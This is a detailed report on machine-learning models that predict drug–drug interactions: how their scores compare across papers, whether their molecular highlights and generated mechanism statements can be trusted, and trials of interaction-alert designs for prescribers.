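Written descriptions seem to help when the drugs are unfamiliar, but every model did badly with two dissimilar new drugs. Shen and colleagues sampled nine interaction types in the test with two new drugs. MSTE, one of the other models, scored 100 on a common type and zero on the other eight, which is the pattern a model would produce if it gave the same answer to every question.

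Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In tests with one new drug, an older model called Decagon scored 55.34 in Xu and colleagues' paper and 11.6 in Shen and colleagues' paper, although both used DrugBank and macro F1. Papers also label the tests differently, with Shen and colleagues using S1 for one new drug and S2 for two, and Sun and colleagues doing the reverse. A buyer who sees "S1" in a vendor's document should ask whether the test used one new drug or two.

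These results matter for explanations because software can highlight parts of a molecule even when the prediction is wrong. For a familiar pair of drugs, a curated database often already contains an explanation written by a person. A prescriber would gain most from a machine-made explanation when a drug is new and the database has no explanation for it, but the prediction is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

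A model may score well on unseen pairs partly because it identifies a drug by some distinctive fragment and has learned that the drug has many interactions. A highlight on that fragment would show how the model identified the drug, but the fragment may have nothing to do with the interaction.

### How software colours a molecule

Most of the structure-based models described here produce highlights from attention weights. For each pair of drugs, the software adds up the model's weights for each atom or group and shows higher totals in a stronger colour. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the weights. *SSF-DDI* uses a variant in which an attention-based layer scores every atom and the developers pick out the highest-scoring substructures.

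But an attention weight is only one part of the calculation. In the invented example, group 1 would get the strongest colour although it adds little to the total. Research on text models has raised the same concern. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they could often change the attention weights a great deal and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this did not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed ways to test when it is informative.

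A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if the numbers representing an atom changed slightly. The software calculates this for every atom and colours those with the largest effect. Unlike an attention weight, a gradient takes the rest of the model's calculation into account. However, it describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole chemical group.

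GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives every bond a weight and adjusts the weights step by step, with a penalty for each bond it keeps. The bonds with high weights at the end form the highlight. It has to repeat this search for each pair of drugs, and a different starting point can lead to a different highlight. If two separate parts of a molecule would each be enough, it may show only one.

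### Checking highlights against a few chosen drugs

Developers usually support their highlights with a handful of examples. *Graph-augmented Convolutional Networks on Drug-Drug Interactions Prediction* (2019) uses the painkiller celecoxib and the epilepsy drug mephenytoin, for which the model predicted an interaction with a confidence of 0.97. The developers highlighted the atoms using the network layer with the highest attention weights. They said the interaction involves CYP2D6.

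The model's only input was the structures of the two drugs, so that link to CYP2D6 came from earlier observations of them. Mephenytoin is better known as a classic test drug for a different enzyme, CYP2C19. The picture would highlight the same atoms whichever enzyme the developers named in the text, so it isn't evidence for either.

*A Multi-Scale Graph Neural Process with Cross-Drug Co-Attention for Drug-Drug Interactions Prediction* (2025) shows highlights from the MPNP-DDI model for four drug pairs. The highlights fall on the aromatic rings of aspirin and warfarin and on the steroid core of digoxin, a heart drug. The developers conclude that the model is not a "black box" and that its agreement with established pharmacology validates what it has learned.

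Four examples can't support that conclusion. Aromatic rings are among the most common features in medicines, so a random highlight would often land on one. The part of aspirin that affects clotting most directly is its acetyl group, which lies outside the ring and which aspirin transfers to an enzyme in platelets. The steroid core makes up much of digoxin, so a random highlight would often land there too.

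Zhu, Shen and Lu (2022), in *Molecular Substructure-Aware Network for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, likewise call their predictions "highly interpretable" based on a case study. These examples show that a highlight can look plausible, but not how often it does. To measure that, the developers would need to sample drug pairs at random, have chemists mark the relevant groups without seeing the model's output, and test whether the model's highlights match those marks better than random highlights of the same size. Even then, a good match would show only that the highlights are plausible, not that the model used those groups.

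Quantitative tests of highlights exist for models of single molecules. *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* (Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp, 2022) used pairs of nearly identical molecules that differ greatly in how strongly they act on a protein. The part that differs must account for the gap, so a highlight can be scored by how well it matches that part. Highlights from older machine-learning methods tended to score better than those from graph neural networks. This result may not apply to drug interactions, which depend on two molecules and often on an enzyme as well. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more advanced model gives a better highlight.

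### Testing whether a highlight is faithful

A deletion test removes the highlighted group and runs the model again. If the model relied on that group, the score should fall further than when the tester removes other groups.

In the invented example, the model gave drugs A and B an interaction probability of 0.92, and a highlight based on attention would mark group 1. Removing group 1 subtracts its contribution of 0.45, which lowers the total from 2.44 to 1.99 and the probability from 0.92 to 0.88. Removing group 2, which has no highlight, subtracts 2.85. This lowers the total to −0.41 and the probability to 0.40, so the model no longer predicts an interaction.

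| Group removed | Highlighted? | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.44 | 0.92 |
| Group 1 | Yes | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| Group 2 | No | −0.41 | 0.40 |

The highlight is misleading because a chemist who trusted it would study group 1, while the prediction depended mostly on group 2. If group 1 is also the group a pharmacologist would expect to matter, the highlight is plausible but unfaithful, and the error is much harder to catch.

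The arithmetic is this simple only because the example holds everything else constant. In a real graph network, removing a group also changes the vectors of the atoms around it. The remaining molecule may be impossible to make and unlike anything in the training data, so the score might fall because the input is unusual, even if the group was unimportant. Testers can reduce this problem by replacing the group with a chemically reasonable substitute and by removing other groups of the same size for comparison.

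Deletion can also miss an important group when a drug has two copies of it and either is enough for the prediction, because removing one barely changes the score. It helps to also run the reverse test, which keeps the highlighted part, removes the rest, and checks whether the prediction holds. Both tests need many drug pairs, since one result is weak evidence about the method.

A different test checks whether the highlight depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and drew the saliency maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so its maps should look different from the originals. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from another method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed and resembled the output of simple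 edge-detection software. People had found such maps convincing because they traced the outline of the object.

Molecules could produce a similar illusion. An atom in a ring has more neighbours than an atom at the end of a chain, so even an untrained graph network treats the two differently. If MPNP-DDI still highlighted aromatic rings after its developers randomised its weights, those highlights would reflect the shape of the molecules rather than anything the model had learned about interactions. Adebayo and colleagues also retrained their models on shuffled labels. The equivalent here would be to train a model on a DrugBank list with interactions randomly assigned to drug pairs, then check whether the highlights change.

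Later work has questioned how much these checks prove. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some failures came from the test images rather than the saliency methods. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can pass easily, because a map of random noise also changes when the weights do. They also found that randomising a network starting from its output layer can leave much of the signal from earlier layers intact. A method therefore needs a closer look if it fails the check, and still needs a deletion test if it passes.

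Developers can also test the highlights on made-up interactions whose cause they know. They could label thousands of drug pairs as interacting whenever one drug contains a certain chemical group and the other contains a second group, then train the model on those labels. If the model predicts well, it has almost certainly learned to detect those two groups or something that closely tracks them, and the developers can count how often the highlights mark the groups. Real interactions are more complicated, but a highlighting method that fails this test is unlikely to work on them.

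### Why a faithful highlight may not name an enzyme

Even if a highlight passes all these tests and the model did use the triazole ring marked in itraconazole, a chemist still has to supply the link between that ring and CYP enzymes, because the model's inputs and outputs do not include enzymes.

The ring doesn't show which enzyme the drug inhibits either. Fluconazole, another antifungal, also contains triazole rings, but it inhibits CYP2C19 strongly and CYP3A4 only moderately. A prescriber choosing a drug to combine with one of these antifungals would see the same coloured ring for both but need different advice for each.

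Highlighting part of simvastatin's structure is no more helpful to someone looking for a substitute. Pravastatin has almost the same pair of fused rings at its core, but itraconazole barely affected its level in the volunteer trial. If the highlight covers the shared core, a reader might wrongly conclude that pravastatin carries the same risk. A highlight is even less informative for digoxin, whose level often rises because another drug blocks P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps digoxin out of cells. Highlighting digoxin's steroid core would not show that the cause is a transporter rather than an enzyme.

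A model that takes in biological facts can provide more help in explaining an interaction's mechanism. In a network like Hetionet, a path could run from itraconazole to the gene for CYP3A4 and on to simvastatin, and would include the enzyme's name. A written mechanism statement can start from such a path, but someone must still check that the path is true and that the model relied on it.

Structural highlights have more obvious uses outside the clinic. The developers of the 2019 model suggested using them to draw drug designers' attention to undesirable substructures. A medicinal chemist can then make a version of the molecule without the substructure and measure whether it still inhibits the enzyme. Model developers can also use highlights, for instance to discover that a model relies on a fragment common to drugs with many recorded interactions. A prescriber can't alter the molecule and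 has to decide within seconds whether to change the order.

*SSF-DDI* says accurate predictions can help physicians make safer treatment decisions, but its evidence consists of prediction scores and case studies. No published experiment appears to have shown prescribers molecular highlights in an interaction alert and measured their decisions. A coloured triazole ring alone would give a doctor little of what the interviewed clinicians asked for, such as how severe the harm could be or which drug to use instead.

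## Producing a mechanism statement and checking it

A developer who wants an alert to mention CYP3A4 can look up the drug pair in a curated source, trace a path through facts about each drug, train a model to write explanations, or ask a general language model. Any of these methods can give a correct statement for simvastatin with itraconazole because that pair is well documented, but their results differ greatly when no database lists a pair.

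### Looking the pair up

DDInter covers about 1,800 drugs approved in the US and 240,000 interactions between them. Its compilers took the explanations from journal articles and medication guides, and a team of clinical pharmacists reviewed them. According to Sun and colleagues, these interactions share only 5,560 mechanisms, or about one for every 43 pairs. An entry therefore often describes a group, such as strong CYP3A4 inducers, without giving the size of the effect for the specific pair.

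DrugBank lists far more drug pairs, but its free download has only a short sentence for each, mostly about the effect. A developer who needs the cause has to get it from DDInter or from DrugBank's separate records of the enzymes that act on each drug or that the drug blocks.

If a drug pair is missing from the database, a lookup returns nothing. The pair may be missing because researchers found no interaction, because nobody has looked for one, or because nobody has entered a published finding. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that its researchers confirmed nine severe interactions that journals had described but DrugBank had never listed.

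### Tracing a path through an enzyme

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4" and "CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin". A program can join these two links into a path and turn the path into a sentence. It needs good records for each drug but no entry for the pair. DDInter's 1,800 drugs could form about 1.6 million pairs, and it lists roughly 15% of them. With 1,800 sets of enzyme facts, a program could search for a path between any two of the drugs. This helps with new drugs, because manufacturers usually test which enzymes break down a drug and which ones it inhibits before it reaches the market.

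The type of link between a drug and an enzyme matters as much as which enzyme it is. Hetionet, the network behind MKGFlow-DDI, links a drug to the gene for an enzyme with the word "binds", which doesn't distinguish a drug that blocks the enzyme from one that the enzyme breaks down. If CYP3A4 breaks down two drugs and neither inhibits or induces it, a path still connects them, but they don't usually change each other's levels.

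Such paths are very common. Vanderbilt estimates that five liver enzymes process about 80% of all drugs. Even if those drugs were spread evenly over the five, about one random pair in eight would share an enzyme. The program therefore also needs data on how strongly the causing drug inhibits the enzyme and how much the affected drug depends on it. It will also miss an added QT effect unless the graph records what each drug does to the heart.

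### Training a model to write the explanation

Sun and colleagues presented ExDDI at the AAAI conference in 2025. They knew of no earlier attempt to generate explanations for predicted interactions. They took drug pairs listed in both DDInter and DrugBank and added an equal number with no known interaction. The test on unseen pairs used 1,363 drugs, with 157,047 pairs for training and 44,870 for testing. For the unseen-drug tests, they held back a fifth of the drugs.

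Sun and colleagues started from MolT5, a 220-million-parameter model already trained to translate between chemical structures and text. Its only input was the two drugs' SMILES strings. They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG1" and "DRUG2" in the training explanations. The model learned to write "positive" or "negative" and then an explanation. Pairs with no known interaction had no explanation to learn from, so their target text described each drug and stated that there were no known direct interactions. The model therefore learned to write a reassuring sentence about pairs whose interactions may just be missing from the databases.

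Two other versions add a separate classifier, which compares parts of the two molecules much as GMPNN-CS does. In one, the classifier's output also becomes the first word of the text. All three versions scored about the same, so the figures below are for the simplest one.

Sun and colleagues compared it with plain retrieval. For each of the two drugs, the program finds the 50 training drugs with the most similar chemical substructures, and it forms all 2,500 pairings between the two sets. It scores each pairing by multiplying the two similarity scores, so neighbours that score 0.9 and 0.8 give a pairing of 0.72. It drops any pairing that is not in the training data and copies the label and explanation of the highest-scoring one left. A third method gave GPT-3.5 five similar pairs as examples and asked it to explain the new pair from the SMILES strings.

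The main score was BLEU, which measures how many words, and runs of up to four words, the generated text shares with the reference text. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not weight words by importance. An invented reference in DDInter's style might read "Coadministration with potent inhibitors of CYP3A4 may significantly increase the plasma concentrations of simvastatin." A generated sentence whose only error is writing CYP2D6 instead of CYP3A4 scores 0.78, as does one whose only error is writing "decrease" instead of "increase". A correct paraphrase, "Itraconazole blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin", scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

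Sun and colleagues also compared 20 outputs per setting with the DDInter text by hand. The last two columns of the table give the number of interacting pairs in each sample for which the method both predicted the interaction and gave an explanation with the same meaning as DDInter's.

| Test on DDInter | BLEU, trained model | BLEU, retrieval | BLEU, GPT-3.5 | Matching explanations, trained model | Matching explanations, retrieval |
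|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| One new drug | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Two new drugs | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The trained model does well when it was trained on both drugs in other combinations. With two new drugs, it is no better than retrieval, which copies from the most similar known pair. The hand-checked samples are small, and even 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to almost 100%, but their results agree with the BLEU scores. They also agree with the macro F1 scores that Sun and colleagues calculated after converting the explanations into effect types. The trained model's score fell from 0.76 on unseen pairs of known drugs to 0.35 with one new drug and 0.18 with two, while retrieval scored 0.50, 0.38 and 0.19.

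For new drugs, a developer might therefore prefer retrieval. The text at least comes from a real entry, and the alert can name the known drug pair that entry describes, so a pharmacist can judge whether the comparison makes sense.

One published example pairs the cancer drug imatinib with retapamulin, an antibiotic ointment. According to DDInter, CYP3A4 inhibitors may raise the level of retapamulin, but the dose doesn't need to change because so little of the drug gets through the skin. The model's output included the right enzyme but reversed the direction of the effect. It stated that oral retapamulin may inhibit CYP3A4 and gave figures for how much retapamulin raises the level of the sedative midazolam. Those figures probably come from training text about another drug. Sun and colleagues graded the output as inexact but relevant, which is fair for a comparison of texts, but in an alert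 it would point the prescriber to the wrong drug.

Learning to explain improved the predictions slightly. With one new drug, the version with a separate classifier reached 84.0% accuracy when trained on DDInter's explanations and 82.6% when trained on the yes-or-no labels alone.

### Giving the model the enzyme facts

ExDDI has to work out an enzyme's name from a chemical structure alone. In the preprint *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) instead gave their 7-billion-parameter model, MARD-7B, each drug's recorded enzymes, transporters, targets and pathways, along with five similar drug pairs whose interaction type was known. The model predicts a mechanism family, a subtype and which drug acts on which, and it lists the facts it used at each step. It can also abstain. For example, it predicts that the antifungal voriconazole inhibits the breakdown of the cancer drug axitinib and so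 raises axitinib's level.

Because the facts come from fixed fields, software can check the citations. If a step includes the claim that a drug inhibits CYP3A4, the software looks for that entry in the drug's record. Riyazat and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0.037%. In their test on new combinations, MARD-7B was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, and 13.9 points more accurate than DDIMDL, the best of the other systems.

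They also tested whether the answer changes when the two drugs swap places in the input, which it shouldn't. A simpler model they had trained to imitate larger ones changed its predicted mechanism family or direction in 51.4% of cases. MARD-7B kept the same family at least 97% of the time, but its complete prediction, including subtype and direction, stayed the same only about 78% of the time. A developer can run this swap test on almost any system without knowing the right answers.

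However, the accuracy figures include many pairs that a model can get right without identifying a mechanism. Riyazat and colleagues derived their labels from the wording of DrugBank's short descriptions, and the largest family, with 42.7% of pairs, covers a raised risk of adverse effects without naming a cause. The citation check also can't catch a mistake in DrugBank, and it can't be used if the record of a new drug's enzymes is still empty.

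### Asking a general language model

GPT-3.5's poor scores in the ExDDI study are weak evidence about today's language models, because GPT-3.5 is old and received chemical strings instead of drug names. Newer tests use names, but most of them score only whether the model finds the interaction and how it grades the severity, not the mechanism.

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked only for major or contraindicated interactions. It returned 726. UpToDate's interaction checker, a curated tool, rated 80 of these as serious enough to change or avoid the treatment, gave 297 a lower grade and listed no interaction for the other 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advised considering a change of therapy.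 Some of the extra warnings may be real, because the researchers used UpToDate as a comparison, not a definitive standard. The model was also a year old when the study appeared. Still, a language model that produces hundreds of unlisted interactions will probably also produce a mechanism for each one.

The evidence on mechanisms is more indirect. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025), from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, tested how models reason about the chain of steps by which a drug treats a disease. The models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, did worse when they had to recall the facts than when the question supplied them. They also did much worse when the researchers altered a link in the middle of the chain than when they altered the first link from the drug. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* used China's pharmacist licensing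 exam and found lower accuracy on questions about chemical structures and drug mechanisms. Some models also invented drug names and doses. Neither test covered interactions, but both are reasons to give the model the enzyme facts instead of relying on what it recalls.

Many medical tools use retrieval, which means they search a trusted collection of sources and have the language model write its answer from what they find. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* describes one such system, DrugGPT, which draws on clinical knowledge bases so that clinicians can trace the source of an answer.

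The preprint *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compares ClinicalKey AI, which retrieves from the publisher Elsevier's medical literature, with LexiDrug, a curated source, on 280 common and clinically important drug pairs. The comparison includes the mechanism, and the two agreed on it in more than 99% of cases. But the only categories were pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic, so for itraconazole and simvastatin, the incorrect statement that itraconazole induces CYP2D6 would have counted as agreement. The study doesn't show how often ClinicalKey AI named the right enzyme or direction.

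ClinicalKey AI was much more cautious than LexiDrug. It advised avoiding the combination for 174 pairs, compared with 110 for LexiDrug, and modifying the treatment for 32 pairs, compared with 108. Both advised against combining simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors. They differed most on kinase inhibitors with proton pump inhibitors, where ClinicalKey AI often advised stopping the acid reducer altogether.

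ClinicalKey AI also labelled the evidence "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% for LexiDrug. The preprint suggests the software rates a detailed article in a respected journal as strong evidence even if the article describes only a few cases. Retrieval may reduce fabrication, but a prescriber can't judge a source's quality from its label alone.

ClinicalKey AI suggested alternative drugs for 278 of the 280 pairs, and LexiDrug did so for 150. Clinicians ask for alternatives, but nobody checked whether these were safe. The prompt explicitly requested them, which may explain why ClinicalKey AI suggested them so often.

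The routes differ as follows when a pair is new to every database:

| Route | What it produces | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Curated lookup | Nothing | The reader takes the gap to mean the pair is safe |
| Knowledge-graph path | A mechanism, if the records for both drugs are complete | The path is real but the effect is too small to matter |
| Trained model | An explanation or a statement that no interaction is known | Wrong enzyme or direction, especially with new drugs |
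| Language model from memory | Usually a fluent explanation | Invented facts |
| Language model with retrieval | An explanation pieced together from papers on each drug | Weak evidence presented as strong |

### A true statement can hide a bad flag

Suppose a separate program attaches the CYP3A4 explanation to the alert for simvastatin with itraconazole, but the model flagged the pair for another reason. The explanation is unfaithful, but it does little harm here because the mechanism and the warning are both correct.

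If the model flags itraconazole with a drug that itraconazole doesn't affect, the same program will still search for a path between them, and it will often find one because so many drugs pass through the same few enzymes. This path isn't independent support for the warning, although the prescriber may read it that way. The program only searches for a reason for the flag and cannot reject the flag as wrong.

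Text from a trained model has the same problem. ExDDI generates its verdict ("positive") before its explanation, so the explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. Its explanations for wrong verdicts are just as fluent. One version of ExDDI predicted an interaction between the malaria drug artesunate and the cancer drug dabrafenib, although the reference data had none. The explanation mentioned a third drug, lumefantrine, which is often combined in one tablet with artemether, a close relative of artesunate. The text had probably come from artemether's entry.

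That mistake is easy to spot. GPT-3.5 made a subtler one when it said that zinc supplements might reduce the absorption of daunorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, and advised taking the two a few hours apart. Zinc does reduce the absorption of some tablets, but patients receive daunorubicin through a vein, so it isn't absorbed from the gut.

### A checking procedure

A reviewer, ideally a pharmacist, can check a statement in five steps.

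1. Split the statement into separate claims, and check the enzyme and direction in each. The claims should say which drug acts, whether it inhibits or induces the enzyme, whether that enzyme clears the other drug, and whether the other drug's level rises or falls.
2. Find a source for each claim, such as a drug label or a trial, and read the passage. A second generated answer doesn't count as a source.
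3. Look up the size of the effect, or estimate it from the exposure formula. Check the dose and how the patient takes the drug, since an ointment or an injection can change the answer.
4. Compare the statement with the model's prediction. This tells the reviewer more if the program wrote the statement without seeing the flag and was free to answer that the drugs don't interact.
5. If a necessary claim has no source, leave the mechanism out and say that it is unknown.

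The table applies these steps to simvastatin with itraconazole and to an invented statement: "Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which breaks down pravastatin, so pravastatin builds up and can damage muscle." We assume the interaction model predicted a raised statin level in both cases.

| Check | Simvastatin with itraconazole | Invented statement about pravastatin |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme and direction | Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin rises | The first claim is true, but CYP3A4 barely contributes to clearing pravastatin |
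| Source | The simvastatin label and the 1998 volunteer trial | The same trial contradicts the statement |
| Size | At least a tenfold rise in AUC | A slight rise that was not statistically significant |
| Agreement with the flag | Yes | Yes, and both are wrong |
| Decision | Show the mechanism | Reject the statement and review the flag |

The false statement is persuasive because it begins with a well-known fact and ends with a real side effect of statins. The error is in the middle link, CYP3A4's role in clearing pravastatin. Under the exposure formula, even if CYP3A4 handled 5% of pravastatin's clearance, blocking it completely would raise exposure by only about 5%. A reviewer who checked only that itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, or only that the statement matched the flag, would have approved the false statement.

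Agreement also doesn't show that the model used the stated mechanism. If the model takes enzyme facts as input, developers can delete the record that itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4 and rerun the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the model was relying on something else. MARD-7B, for example, could be relying on the five similar pairs in its input. ExDDI and the structure-based models have no enzyme record to delete. For these models, developers can include "Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4" in an alert but shouldn't present it as the reason the model flagged the pair.

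If the mechanism is left out, a hospital might still warn prescribers about a predicted interaction of unknown cause, or it might send the drug pair to a pharmacist first. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a system abstain and pass the case to a clinician when its confidence is low or its output conflicts with existing evidence. It also recommends recording the inputs, prompts and model version behind each output. Without that record, a pharmacist who finds a wrong statement can't easily tell which other alerts share the error.

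Checking every drug pair by hand would be slow, but software can do part of the work. It can confirm that each enzyme claim matches the drug's record, reject statements that change when the two drugs are entered in reverse order, and group the rest by mechanism. Pharmacists could then review one wording for simvastatin with any strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and spend more time on unusual pairs.

### Checking whether patients come to harm

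Checking the pharmacology in a mechanism statement does not establish whether the interaction harms patients. Jeong (2025) argues in a Vanderbilt dissertation, *Translational Informatics Approaches for Studying Cytochrome P450-Mediated Drug Interactions*, that researchers understand the enzyme mechanisms fairly well but still struggle to identify which interactions cause harm in practice.

In *Discovering Severe Adverse Reactions From Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interactions Through Literature Analysis*, Jeong, Su and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of evidence. They used a language-processing model to search 160,321 articles from 1962 to 2023 for interactions that involved any of five liver enzymes and a severe reaction. This left 111 candidates. They then looked for the same reactions in the records of about 3.4 million patients, most at Vanderbilt and the rest in All of Us, a research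 programme of the US National Institutes of Health. For each candidate, they compared patients who took both drugs over the same period with patients who took only one.

According to Zitu and colleagues, the records supported 17 of the 111 candidates, including the nine that were missing from DrugBank. One was hallucinations in patients who took the painkiller tramadol with the antifungal fluconazole. The largest effect was for the opioid methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a combination associated with 35.8 times the odds of dangerously slow or shallow breathing.

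Starting from a mechanism makes this kind of search more credible. Testing every possible pair against every possible harm would produce thousands of chance associations, whereas each of these 111 candidates already had a published report and an enzyme that could plausibly explain it. The other 94 may still be harmful, since even among 3.4 million patients, only a few may have taken a rare combination.

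Patient records can also mislead. People take ciprofloxacin because they have an infection, and a serious infection can impair breathing. Another confirmed pair, the cancer drug ibrutinib and the heart drug amiodarone, is linked to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors prescribe amiodarone for atrial fibrillation, so some of these patients may have had the condition before they took the combination. Statistical adjustment can reduce such problems but seldom eliminates them.

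Genetic differences offer a further test, which Jeong discusses in the dissertation. Some people are born with little or no activity in one of these enzymes. If an interaction causes harm by blocking that enzyme, these people should be at higher risk from the affected drug even without the inhibitor. An infection or an existing heart condition would be much less likely to produce that pattern.

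## Do better-explained interaction alerts change prescribing?

A doctor can read a correct explanation of an interaction and still place the order unchanged. To test whether the explanation matters, researchers would have to vary only the explanation and compare the resulting orders. Many studies make a broader comparison. For example, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of research up to the end of 2024, compares care with interaction-checking software to similar care without it. Even a clear benefit would not show which part of the alert message had helped.

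A few studies added patients' test results or endorsements from senior doctors to interaction alerts, or changed the alerts' layout, but none changed only the description of the mechanism. The researchers also measured different outcomes, as some recorded real orders, some counted errors with invented patients, and some asked doctors what they would do.

### Adding the patient's test results

Several common heart and blood pressure drugs raise blood potassium, and taking two of them together can cause hyperkalaemia, a potassium level high enough to disturb the heart rhythm. In *Adherence to drug–drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*, Duke, Li and Dexter (2012) tested whether doctors respond better to alerts about these combinations when they can see the patient's own results. They randomly assigned 1,029 outpatient physicians to receive either ordinary alerts or alerts that also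 displayed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) for six months. The idea built on *A Successful Model and Visual Design for Creating Context-Aware Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, in which Duke and Bolchini (2011) had worked out how to add patient data to alerts from different drug databases.

Patients counted as high-risk if their potassium was above 5.0 mEq/L or their creatinine was at least 1.5 mg/dL. The table gives adherence, meaning how often doctors followed the alert by not prescribing the combination.

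| Patients | Alert with test results | Ordinary alert |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Normal risk | 14.6% | 18.6% |

If doctors had used the results to judge each patient, adherence should have risen for high-risk patients and perhaps fallen for the others. But for high-risk patients, adherence hardly differed between doctors who saw the results and those who didn't (p = 0.71), although the trial could have missed a small benefit. For patients at normal risk, adherence did fall, with doctors who saw the results going ahead with the order significantly more often. A normal potassium level may have reassured them, and for some patients that would have been sound judgement.

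The trial recorded only whether doctors prescribed the combination. A doctor who prescribed both drugs but lowered a dose or ordered a potassium test for the following week counted as ignoring the alert. Horn and Hansten, two pharmacy professors, discuss this limit in Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013). They also describe a small chart review that suggests some overrides were less harmless than they seemed. Of the ten patients with the highest starting potassium whose doctors went ahead, four developed hyperkalaemia and two of those needed hospital treatment. None of the ten patients with the lowest starting potassium developed it. The high-potassium patients were already closer to the danger level, so the drugs may not have caused every case. But potassium was clearly useful information, and doctors who saw it still followed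 about the same share of alerts for both risk groups.

This is the cleanest test of a single component, because the two alerts differed only in the patient data. It weakens the assumption that doctors will act on relevant information once it is on the screen, but it provides no evidence about the effect of adding a mechanism.

Horn and Hansten suggested a more forceful alert that spells out the possible outcome, uses urgent colours and requires a response for the most dangerous drug pairs. The evidence on compulsory responses is mixed. Researchers had already tested one for warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, in a trial that randomised 1,963 clinicians. Clinicians took the action the researchers wanted after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of the ordinary, passive ones. In an earlier simulation, the error rate was 3.6 times higher with alerts that prescribers could ignore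 than with alerts they had to answer. *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) describes that simulation and an investigation in which treatment was delayed by an alert that doctors could not easily override.

### Adding reasons to trust the alert

Doctors may also dismiss an alert because they do not trust its source. *Design and Evaluation of Trust–Eliciting Cues in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chattopadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2018) started from fieldwork on how doctors take advice from colleagues. It tested ten "trust cues", based on who endorses a warning, what happened to earlier patients and how the warning is worded. Each cue appeared in its own version of an interaction alert, and the control was the existing alert from an Indianapolis prescribing system. None of the cues explained how the drugs interact.

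The study had 70 participants, 65 of them interns or residents. Of the 70, 52 took a survey and 18 took part in a simulation. In the survey, the physicians read a patient case and then saw six alerts in random order. After each alert, they rated how likely they were to continue with the order and how convincing, trustworthy, helpful, annoying and manipulative the alert was. They then repeated this for a second case with six endorsed alerts. A database failure destroyed some answers about continuing the order, which left 29 physicians for that question.

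| Cue | What the alert added | Stated likelihood of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | The physician's own record with the drugs | Lower than for the control |
| Department head with data | An endorsement and figures from the hospital | Lower than for the control |
| Collaboration | Advice from colleagues | Lower than for the control |
| Empathy | More sympathetic wording | No significant difference reported |
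| Transparency | A reminder that colleagues could see an override | No significant difference reported |
| Department head alone | An endorsement without figures | Not compared with the control |
| Department head with empathy | An endorsement in sympathetic wording | Not compared with the control |
| Literature | A reference to a journal article | Not compared with the control |
| Institute of Medicine | An endorsement from a national body | Not compared with the control |
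| Chief of quality | An endorsement from a hospital executive | Not compared with the control |

The control alert appeared only with the first case, so the survey can't show whether an alert with a journal reference works better than an ordinary one. In the second set, physicians said they were less likely to override the alert that named the department head and included data than the alert that named the chief of quality.

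Several physicians found endorsements without figures patronising. One did not see why the chair's unsolicited opinion should change a clinical judgement. The transparency alert was meant to encourage responsibility, but some read it as a threat, and one replied, "Sue me." Responses to a journal reference were mixed. One physician found it more trustworthy but doubted there would be time to read the trial.

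Acceptance of an alert is not a reliable sign of trust. Physicians said they were less likely to override the collaborative alert than the control, but they also rated it as more manipulative, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no significant gain in trustworthiness.

These findings concern what physicians said they would do. The physicians also saw six versions of an alert for the same case in a row, which draws attention to small differences in wording. A physician on a ward sees one version and may read only the first line.

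The simulation was meant to get closer to real behaviour. Each of the 18 physicians treated six fictional patients in a working copy of the prescribing system, and each patient triggered a different alert. To imitate interruptions, the physicians also had to press a key whenever a square on a second screen changed colour. Researchers then showed them the alerts again and asked about their decisions.

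According to the paper's abstract, physicians in the simulation were less likely to override alerts that included an endorsement and data, a record of earlier actions, or advice from peers. However, the results section describes themes from the interviews and does not report how many orders physicians cancelled or continued after each alert, so no published numbers support the claim about observed behaviour.

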